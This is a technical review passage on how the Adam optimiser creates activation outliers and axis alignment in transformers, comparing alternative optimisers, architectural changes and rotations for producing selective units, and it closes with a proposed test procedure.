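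One experiment, which *S2D* (2026) cites as evidence against Adam, trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

*From Attention to Activation* gives a wider comparison, using a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. All the runs in the table had a single normalisation gain and a modified softmax, which the next part of this section explains. OrthoAdam, described earlier, runs Adam on rotated gradients, here with fixed random rotations.

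| Optimiser | Mean kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, which like Adam uses a separate step size for each parameter, also produced outliers. The perplexities show that a network can predict well without large outliers, but not that SGD is the better optimiser, because the SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others. The kurtosis of 5.0 for SGD with momentum is higher than the symmetry argument predicts and probably too high to be chance, so the axes may still have had a small influence.

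OrthoAdam provides the strongest evidence that Adam's choice of axes causes the outliers. It keeps Adam's averages and separate step sizes but computes them along random axes. With this change, the outliers disappeared. The independent-rotations model is similar, because storing rotated weights is equivalent to rotating the gradients.

Axes learned from the gradients can also reduce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found this when testing SOAP, an optimiser that uses such axes. The paper measures outliers by taking the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over many tokens, then dividing the average fourth power of these sizes by the square of their average second power. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and equals the number of coordinates if one dominates, so its values aren't comparable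 with those in the table.

In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered this measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Rounding the weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity to 59.0 for the AdamW model and to 16.4 for the SOAP model.

### The first token and the normalisation gains

Attention heads in many language models put much of their attention on the first token, even when it carries little meaning. Softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, makes the weights add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to. The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than one.

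The table separates the effects of the softmax and the optimiser in a longer experiment with the 130-million-parameter GPT-2.

| Optimiser | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Adam | Modified | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

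Changing the softmax mainly helped the first token, and changing the optimiser mainly helped the others. Neither change was enough alone. In a Llama-style model of about the same size, OrthoAdam had no effect with the ordinary softmax, where the kurtosis of later tokens stayed at about 170, but reduced it to 6.9 with the modified softmax. These results suggest that outliers and attention to the first token interact, although the paper describes them as unrelated.

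Other comparisons also implicate attention. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a kurtosis below 10 in models with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, and spikes above 30 in softmax transformers such as Qwen2.5. But these models differ in other ways too. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that changing the normalisation in both the token-level and residual pathways helps more consistently than changing only the token-level softmax.

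Normalisation gains can also sustain outliers. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, kurtosis was 3.0 when normalisation used a single gain, but 380.9 with RMSNorm and 188.4 with LayerNorm, which both have a separate gain for each coordinate. Per-coordinate gains make the architecture itself depend on the axes, so rotating the gradients can't restore the symmetry.

But removing the gains doesn't prevent high kurtosis if Adam uses the ordinary axes. Kurtosis was still 140.0 in the Adam run with a single gain. He et al. removed the learned gains completely, and the resulting method had the highest kurtosis under AdamW of the normalisation methods they compared.

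They also designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. It scales down each block's contribution to the stream and normalises only the queries and keys, to keep attention stable. A 7-billion-parameter model with this design matched the loss of an ordinary one over 6 billion training tokens. Its kurtosis, averaged over layers, stayed below 10, while the ordinary model's rose above 600. Both used AdamW, so Adam's separate step sizes don't produce extreme outliers in every architecture.

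### Models trained with Muon

Muon treats all rotations of a matrix's rows and columns alike, so it should not favour particular axes, at least for the matrices it trains. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations |
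|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | About 100,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 934.3 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361.35 | 11.7 | About 1,000,000 |
| Muon and two architectural changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 |

Training with Muon but keeping Adam for the embeddings, a common combination, hardly reduced the outliers. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced them more, but the model remained unusable at 4 bits.

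The last row keeps Adam for the embeddings but adds two changes. One gives each normalisation layer a single gain. The other adds a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output head, so that large values in the embeddings can spread over many coordinates. These matrices start as rotations and can be multiplied into the embeddings after training. With only one of the two changes, the excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which was used.

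Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, and it stayed free of outliers. At 4 bits it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model, and training took about 2% longer. This comparison didn't include a run with Adam and both architectural changes, so it doesn't show how much of the result depends on Muon.

Changing the optimiser after pretraining seems to matter much less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Muon and Adam and reports only small differences in activation kurtosis. The Muon models had lower kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks. An optimiser that treats all axes alike has no particular tendency to undo an existing alignment.

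Researchers can also penalise extreme activations directly. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes one such penalty, which lowers the largest values from over 10,000 to below 20.

### Why Anthropic's rotated models trained at full speed

Elhage and colleagues found that their rotated models trained as well as the original, but Maes and colleagues found that randomly rotating all the weights of GPT-2 slowed Adam by 16%. The rotations in the two experiments mixed different sets of weights.

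The shared rotation couldn't have slowed training, because it leaves Adam's steps unchanged. Independent rotations do change Adam's path, but they mix weights only along the side of each matrix that faces the stream:

- In a matrix that reads from the stream, they mix the weights that lead into the same unit. Maes and colleagues found that this caused no slowdown when they applied it to whole networks.
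- In a matrix that writes to the stream, they mix the weights that come from the same hidden unit. This was worse than mixing the weights into a unit in the vision transformer that Maes and colleagues tested.
- In the embeddings, they mix the coordinates of a single token's vector, which did no noticeable harm to GPT-2.

A global rotation also mixes weights from different units, layers and tokens. Rare tokens then lose their separate step sizes, which probably accounts for part of the slowdown. The two studies' results are still hard to reconcile for the value matrices, where Maes and colleagues found that mixing even just the weights that feed into a single unit hurt training. Elhage and colleagues may have missed a small slowdown, since they only judged that the loss curves converged to within noise.

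OrthoAdam may slightly worsen performance. *From Attention to Activation* claims no loss in performance, but its main comparison changes both the softmax and the optimiser. In all six comparisons that changed only the optimiser, which used models of 60 and 130 million parameters, perplexity was the same or slightly worse with OrthoAdam. The largest increase was from 31.9 to 32.4.

### How separate step sizes could produce outliers

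Adam's dependence on the axes doesn't by itself explain why a few coordinates grow so large. If the gradient is always (10, 1), Adam takes equal steps along both axes, which makes the coordinates more equal than gradient descent would. Something else in training must turn the separate step sizes into outliers.

He et al. found that lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing training in their small models. Raising ε, the constant in Adam's denominator, also reduced them. When ε is large compared with √v, dividing by √v + ε is almost the same as dividing by a constant, so Adam behaves more like SGD with momentum. In the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary normalisation, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but training became much slower.

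They also split the change in kurtosis at each step into terms proportional to the learning rate, its square and higher powers. Growth came mainly from the smaller terms, those in the square and higher powers, rather than from the largest term, which is proportional to the learning rate itself. This fits the sensitivity to the learning rate, but it doesn't explain which coordinates will grow.

Another clue is that outliers tend to appear when different tokens have similar vectors. Scale the vectors so that their squared entries average 1, and let K be the kurtosis measure used by He and colleagues, d the number of coordinates and Cᵢⱼ the average product of coordinates i and j. Then

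average of (x·y)² over all pairs of tokens = dK + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where x and y are the vectors of the two tokens. If every token has the vector (√2, 0), the left side is 4, K is 2 and the last term is 0. If every token has the vector (1, 1), the left side is still 4, but K is 1 and the last term is 2. The similarity between tokens fixes the total, and the choice of axes determines how much of it appears as kurtosis.

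In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average correlation between tokens above 0.8. Both peaked at about the same time in training. The identity doesn't show which causes the other. He and colleagues note that the connection depends on the optimiser.

Adam can itself make tokens more alike. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed how this happens in models that use the same embeddings for input and output. At the output, the gradient for token i's embedding is

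gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h

where h is the network's final vector, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the token, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the yᵢ, so the gradients of all the tokens add up to zero. These gradients therefore leave the mean embedding unchanged under SGD. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of that token's own v, which is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. Rare tokens get relatively larger steps, the steps no longer cancel, and the embeddings drift away from the origin together.

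Coupled Adam prevents this by averaging v over all tokens. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the mean embedding from 82% of the average embedding length to 3%, and the loss from 3.03 to 2.97. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss was slightly higher than with Adam after 26 billion tokens (2.448 against 2.433) and about equal after 105 billion.

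Coupled Adam averages v separately for each coordinate, so it still has preferred axes. It removes one source of a large vector common to all tokens, but it is not guaranteed to stop such a vector from lining up with an axis.

De Varda and colleagues suggest another way Adam could align features with the axes. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight between a hidden feed-forward unit and a coordinate of the stream. If a few hidden units come to provide most of a coordinate's input, the coordinate may respond to the same things as those units. Hidden units have privileged axes because of their nonlinearity, and the stream could inherit part of that structure. De Varda and colleagues leave testing this idea to future work.

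### What the outlier dimensions do

In the models examined in *From Attention to Activation*, the same coordinates were large for every input, and the largest weights were those connected to them. The paper therefore suggests that these large coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and don't represent any property of the input.

A constant coordinate can still affect the network through normalisation. The earlier example vector, with 999 standard Gaussian coordinates and one equal to 50, has a root-mean-square size of about 1.9, so RMSNorm shrinks the Gaussian coordinates by nearly half. Deleting the outlier from a trained model would make the Gaussian coordinates almost twice as large after normalisation. So the network may rely on an outlier even if a different training method would have produced an equally good network without one.

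Extreme values on the first token may help an attention head avoid updating the residual stream, an explanation Park and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Bondarenko and others. To avoid an update, the head puts nearly all its attention on an unimportant token, which requires very large differences between attention scores. But Park and colleagues found that heads in their outlier-free model still concentrated on particular tokens, so this behaviour doesn't require outliers.

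It therefore helps to distinguish first-token outliers from those that appear throughout a text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) takes the most prominent coordinate and divides its magnitude on the first token by its magnitude over all tokens. A ratio well above 1 suggests a first-token outlier. The paper also records the fraction of layers in which that coordinate is the largest.

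*S2D* argues that the directions of the largest components in a network are meaningful, but that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimisation. Part of its evidence is that rotations remove outliers without hurting performance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because when *QuaRot* rotates a trained model, the large vector keeps its full length and only stops lying along an axis. The rotation therefore shows that the model doesn't need the alignment, but the model may still need the vector to be that large.

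Training with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax is a better test of whether the activation vector gets shorter. In GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, the average largest value on tokens after the first fell from 7,051 to 132, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. If the residual stream has about 2,000 coordinates, rotating a vector of length 7,051 would leave typical entries of about 160 and a largest entry of around 500. The fall to 132 therefore suggests that the vector also became shorter.

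De Varda and colleagues found a weak alignment between features and axes in 12 language models, which is a different effect from outliers. They measured it with correlations, which don't change when a coordinate is scaled up, so an outlier dimension gets no advantage from its size. The ordinary axes matched the tested features better than random axes did in all 12 models for syntax, and in nine for ratings of emotional meaning. The alignment was also present in Mamba models, so it doesn't depend on attention.

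De Varda and colleagues also scaled every coordinate of the stream to the same variance, then trained linear predictors of these features on it. In every model, the predictors relied more heavily on a few coordinates than they did after random rotations. In the Pythia models, this difference grew most after about 30,000 training steps.

Adam may have caused this alignment, but de Varda and colleagues studied existing models and didn't compare optimisers. The experiments with OrthoAdam, SOAP and Muon compared optimisers but measured outliers rather than features. Running de Varda and colleagues' feature tests on models trained to equal loss with Adam and OrthoAdam would show whether removing the outliers also removes the alignment.

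## Choosing coordinates to encourage selective units

If Adam tends to align activations with the axes in which the weights are stored, choosing those axes might let researchers choose what the units respond to. Suppose researchers have found useful feature directions in an existing model's residual stream, such as one for French text and one for plural nouns. They build a rotation V with those directions as its columns, store a model's weights in the matching coordinates and train with Adam. The change preserves the function, so accuracy is unchanged at the start of training. If Adam does align features with the stored axes, each feature could end up on its own coordinate.

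Two earlier results make this plausible. Elhage and colleagues built a shared rotation into a transformer and found that the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates of the stored weights, so an experimenter can choose where Adam's special axes lie. De Varda and colleagues found that features in language models line up slightly better with the ordinary axes than with random ones.

No published experiment seems to have trained a network in coordinates chosen to match features and then measured how selective its units became. The studies of rotated and preconditioned training described earlier measured loss, speed or outliers. The closest study is *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022), which compares the selectivity of hidden units under SGD, Adadelta and Adam. Smaller batches gave more selective units with both SGD and Adam, and adding hidden layers tended to help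 with Adadelta and Adam. The paper suggests that selectivity may be related to how much training fluctuates. It compares optimisers and their settings, so its results can't show what a change of coordinates would do.

### When a rotation only renames the axes

Before training, a network has no feature directions to align the axes with. Training determines which direction in the residual stream represents French text, for example, and a direction from an older model has no meaning in a network that starts from random weights.

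Suppose ordinary training puts French on the seventh coordinate of the stream, s. If we instead store the weights in the coordinates x = Vᵀs and start from the same stored numbers, Adam receives the same gradients and takes the same steps, as in the shared-rotation model. French therefore ends up on the seventh coordinate of x, which corresponds to the seventh column of V in the stream. The researchers may have intended that column for plural nouns. The rotation has moved Adam's favoured axes and everything Adam puts on them, so the units are exactly as selective as before. This holds as long as nothing else distinguishes directions in the stream, which requires a normalisation with a single gain.

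A rotation can do more if something fixes the feature directions in advance. A trained checkpoint already has feature directions, so one can rotate it to align them with the axes and then continue training. Input data can also fix directions, as the pixels of an image do for the first layer.

Elementwise activation functions single out particular directions in the hidden layers too, as Bird's experiments showed, but the usual stored coordinates already use the activation function's axes. Moving the activation function's axes would change the architecture, not just the coordinates.

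### Adam tends to spread weight

Even when the axes match the features, Adam may not concentrate weight on them. The clearest results concern a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x. If some w classifies every training example correctly, lengthening it keeps lowering the logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction matters, which the optimiser determines.

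*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the direction with the largest margin for a fixed maximum absolute weight. The margin is the lowest score of any training example, where a positive score favours the correct class. Gradient descent instead approaches the direction with the largest margin for a fixed sum of squared weights.

Suppose every example in one class is (3, 1) and every example in the other is (−3, −1). The table gives the best weights under three limits.

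| Limit on the weights | Best weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight is 1 (Adam) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Sum of squares is 1 (gradient descent) | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 |
| Sum of absolute values is 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |

Only the last row gives a unit that reads a single input. Adam ends up furthest from such a unit because, under a limit on the largest weight, every input that helps at all gets the full weight. Rotating the axes so that the examples become (3.16, 0) and (−3.16, 0) would remove the second input's influence. But if a weakly related feature left even 0.01 in the second coordinate, Adam would again tend towards weights of (1, 1). Outlier dimensions are consistent with this, because a coordinate can be large on every token without carrying a feature.

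The proof covers Adam when it uses the whole dataset at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step instead reaches the gradient-descent solution, which favours no axes. For other datasets, the solution depends on the data in a more complicated way. These results don't establish what Adam does in a deep network trained on batches, but they give no reason to expect it to favour sparse weights.

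### Storing each weight as a product

A different reparameterisation does favour sparse weights. It stores two numbers, u and v, for each weight and computes w = uv, or w = u⊙v for a whole vector. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, the slopes for u and v are vg and ug. With very small gradient-descent steps, they therefore change at the rates

du/dt = −vg and dv/dt = −ug

The product rule then gives

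dw/dt = v du/dt + u dv/dt = −(u² + v²) g

This is the earlier PPᵀ rule with P = (v, u). The difference u² − v² stays constant during training, because its rate of change is −2uvg + 2uvg = 0. If u and v start with the same magnitude, they keep it, so u² + v² = 2|w| and

dw/dt = −2|w| g

A weight that is ten times larger therefore changes ten times faster. Small weights stay small for a long time, while a weight with a consistently steep slope grows faster and faster.

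A balanced weight can never leave zero or change sign, but a small imbalance between u and v fixes this. If k = u² − v², the rate becomes −√(4w² + k²) g, so a weight at zero still moves at a rate of |k| times its slope. For example, starting with v = 0 and a small nonzero u gives w = 0 and lets the weight move in either direction.

For example, suppose only the first of two inputs matters and the true weights are (1, 0), but noise in the training labels moves the minimum of the loss to (1.1, 0.1). The loss is half the squared distance from that minimum, and both weights start at 0.01. The table shows how much noise the second weight has picked up by the time the first reaches 1.

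| Method | Second weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w | 0.092 |
| Equal steps for both weights, as in a simplified Adam | 0.100 |
| Gradient descent on u and v | 0.017 |

With equal steps, the second weight has fully fitted its noise by the time the first has reached only 0.1. All three methods eventually reach (1.1, 0.1), so the product form helps only if training stops early enough.

Training u and v with Adam would remove most of the benefit. If each step depends only on the sign of the slope, w moves by about −2η√|w| sign(g). Two weights of equal size then grow equally fast even if one has a much steeper slope, so in this example the second weight again absorbs all its noise before the first has grown much.

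### Why a preference for axes can help

Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2025), in *How rotation invariant algorithms are fooled by noise on sparse targets*, prove that rotation-invariant learners do badly on sparse problems when the labels are noisy. A learner is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to all its training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged, so it has no preferred axes. Networks trained by gradient descent have this property if their first layer is fully connected and starts from Gaussian weights.

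Such a learner does equally well on every rotated version of a problem. If only the first input matters, rotating the problem can produce any weight vector of the same length, and nearly all of these use many inputs. So the learner can't do better on the sparse version than the best possible method does on average over all the versions.

The preprint, *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, gives exact limits. With d inputs, md training examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of a rotation-invariant learner, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

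((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

An update closely related to gradient descent on u and v has an error of roughly σ² log d/(md). With 1,024 inputs, about 123,000 examples and σ² = 1, a rotation-invariant learner has an error of at least 0.0083. If the update is stopped after 128 steps, its error is below 0.0012 with 99.9% probability, and in simulations its error was far below that bound. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

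The theorem assumes inputs that spread equally in all directions, so Warmuth and colleagues also tried images of clothing. An ordinary network and one with product weights in its first layer each reached 85% accuracy. After the researchers added as many random pixels as there were real ones, the product network stayed at 85% and the ordinary one fell to 71%. The ordinary network gave the random pixels almost as much weight as the real ones.

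*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the theory to classification. When the training data give each example's class but not the probability of that class, any rotation-invariant method trained on n examples has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n.

These results support using some algorithms that prefer axes, but not all of them. In the same analysis, Adagrad and Adam curved away from the sparse target and learned the noise before the signal. The natural gradient doesn't benefit from the product form, because its path doesn't depend on the coordinates.

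Sparse weights do not guarantee selective units. They make a unit depend on few inputs, but a unit that depends on a single pixel responds to every picture that is bright at that point. If the units in the layer below are already selective, sparse weights can preserve that selectivity in the next layer.

### Non-negative units and weight decay

*Complete or Sparse* identifies conditions under which each unit must represent a single variable. The theorem assumes that independent, non-negative variables underlie each class of data, and that the network has exactly as many units as variables, with no negative activations. The result applies to the network with the smallest average squared activation among those that predict perfectly and have the same total variance within classes.

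A two-unit example shows why mixing increases the sum of the units' average squares. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and non-negative, each with mean 1 and variance 1. A selective layer outputs (z₁, z₂), while a mixed layer outputs (0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂). Both layers have a total variance of 2. The selective units each have mean 1, so their average squares add up to 2 + 1² + 1² = 4. The mixed units each have mean 1.4, so theirs add up to 2 + 1.4² + 1.4² = 5.92. If the variables had mean zero instead and the units could be negative, both sums would be 2.

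The experiments used five variables, five ReLU units and the Adam optimiser. The theorem limits activations, but the experiments used weight decay, which tends to shrink activations by shrinking the weights. In the table, a run counts as aligned if the average correlation between matched units and variables reached 0.90 within a million updates. The median number of updates covers only the aligned runs.

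| Weight decay | Aligned runs | Median updates needed | Median final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 640,000 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 569,000 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 297,000 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 133,500 | 0.987 |

With a weight decay of 0.03, alignment persisted under moderate departures from the theorem's assumptions, such as some dependence between the variables. It was much more sensitive to negative values. Flipping the sign of each variable with probability 0.1 lowered the correlation to 0.770.

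The closest thing to evidence for the original proposal comes from units with a linear output. With the same weight decay, they reached a correlation of 0.968, although the theorem doesn't cover them. A linear classifier takes these units as input, so rotating them and adjusting the classifier to match would change neither the predictions nor the sum of squared weights. This means neither the loss nor the weight decay can explain why the variables ended up on the axes. Adam is the most likely explanation, perhaps together with the initial weights. The paper doesn't report a run with SGD, which could have confirmed this. Without weight decay, the linear units stayed mixed, so Adam's dependence on the axes wasn't enough by itself.

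### Initial biases and learning rates

Networks can reach the same loss with very different numbers of selective units. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) created data with 512 features, each present in one in 64 examples on average. A random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU units had to recover them. The researchers presented each feature separately and called a unit monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

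Changing the learning rate had no visible effect on the final loss, but higher rates produced many more monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such unit, five had two, and the other four had units that were nearly monosemantic.

The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so a unit tuned to one feature also receives small inputs from the others. A negative bias stops these small inputs from activating it. When Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at around −1, networks at every learning rate they tried became highly monosemantic. With biases this low, no unit activates at first, so during the first half of training they applied a little weight decay to the biases, which raised them towards zero until the network could begin to learn.

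To develop selective units on the harder task of computing the features' absolute values, the networks needed a high learning rate or less weight decay on the biases, as well as a negative initial bias. Either change kept the biases negative for longer. Even the most monosemantic networks on the original task kept about 64 units that responded to a large share of the features.

Changing the initial biases changes the starting function, so it isn't a reparameterisation. But it is an easy alternative, and any method based on coordinates should have to outperform it.

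### Finding a rotation after training

One can also train a network as usual and look for better coordinates afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues propose the Interaction Basis for this. They argue that parts of a network that make no difference to its behaviour obscure what it computes. For instance, a layer's activations may never vary in some directions, and variation in others may have no effect on later layers. The Interaction Basis is a set of coordinates unaffected by this kind of redundancy, and they give some evidence that its features have fewer interactions with one another.

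The Local Interaction Basis, a 2024 version from the same group, aligns the coordinates with the directions that most affect the next layer. Its features interacted more sparsely than principal components did in networks for modular addition and image classification, but the method brought no substantial improvement in language models.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, work on one hidden unit at a time. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of the unit's weight vectors, w, and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for every token in the vocabulary. A high kurtosis of these scores means that the vector strongly affects only a few tokens. The method then has four steps:

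1. Learn a reflection that turns w into a vector v whose scores have high kurtosis, with a penalty on the angle between v and w.
2. Save v as one of the unit's "channels".
3. Hide the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds something else.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

The method needs no text until the evaluation. Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on 100 random units from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with sparse autoencoders, which learn many more directions than a layer has units and represent each activation vector using only a few of those directions.

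| Test | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoders | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts matching a channel's description activate the unit more than neutral texts | 0.46–0.71 | 0.33–0.49 | 0.17–0.25 |
| A language model picks the right channel for an activating text from five descriptions | 0.49–0.60 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.20 |

Removing a channel from a unit's output weights also cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87 to 90% in text the model generated from those weights. The tokens of other channels became somewhat more frequent. The autoencoders learned their directions from the residual stream rather than the weights of single units, so the comparison may favour ROTATE. In three of the four layers, 42 to 54% of ROTATE's channels failed the first test.

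ROTATE gives each channel its own reflection, so it doesn't produce new coordinates for a layer. A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so only the penalty keeps the channels close to the original weights. The method describes what a mixed unit does without making it less mixed.

### More features than units

Superposition, described at the start, limits what any rotation can achieve. Jermyn and colleagues gave their networks 64 numbers to represent 512 features, so at most 64 features could have had an axis each, and the other 448 would still have had to share those coordinates.

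Features can be recoverable even when no basis separates them. In another experiment from *Complete or Sparse*, a network compressed 16 variables into eight numbers, with only one to three variables active at a time. The best linear map back to the variables explained only about half of their variance, but a method that searched for a solution with few active variables recovered them almost perfectly. Even a method without access to the true variables found directions that matched them with a correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, though it did worse with two or three. Sparse autoencoders are used for this reason, because they can find more directions than there are units.

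Another solution is to add units. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues could give every feature its own unit because they had twice as many hidden units as features. *DUNE* (2026) adds units after training by splitting a mixed unit into several subunits, one for each concept, whose incoming weights add up to those of the original unit. The ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs, so a ReLU network keeps its function only if it adds the subunits' values together before applying the original activation function. Unlike a rotation, both approaches make the network larger.

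### How to test the proposal

The following procedure starts with the cheapest test and moves to a language model only if that test succeeds.

1. Repeat the five-variable experiment with linear outputs and a weight decay of 0.03, using Adam, SGD, and Adam with the output units stored in randomly rotated coordinates. If Adam causes the alignment, the variables should line up with the stored axes in both Adam versions and with no particular axes under SGD. If they don't, the proposal has lost its main support.
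2. For a language model, choose a trained checkpoint and work on its residual stream. A new model has no directions to match, and the hidden units already have axes of their own.
3. Choose the features, and set some aside for testing. One can estimate a feature's direction by subtracting the average activation without the feature from the average with it. There can't be more directions than coordinates.
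4. Turn the directions into a rotation. They will rarely be exactly perpendicular, so use the closest set of perpendicular directions and fill the remaining columns at random. Two features 60 degrees apart will each end up 15 degrees from their axes. If the angles are much smaller than that, choose one feature from each group of similar ones.
5. Fold in the normalisation gains and rotate the weights once, then check that the function hasn't changed. Reset the optimiser's averages in every version.
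6. Continue training with the chosen rotation, a random rotation and no rotation, using both Adam and SGD. Use the same weight decay in all six versions, and repeat the comparison at a few other values.
7. Score the units with the protocol given earlier, both immediately after the rotation and at the end. The chosen features will be well aligned from the start because the experimenter put them there, so only later changes count. The features set aside in step 3 give a fairer test of whether Adam moves anything else onto the axes.
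8. Compare the changes under Adam with those under SGD, where the rotation has no effect on training. If alignment fades equally under both, it is cheaper to train normally and rotate the finished model.

For a ReLU layer trained from scratch, it makes more sense to test negative initial biases and product weights. The product weights should be trained with gradient descent. Both methods need a layer with at least as many units as features.
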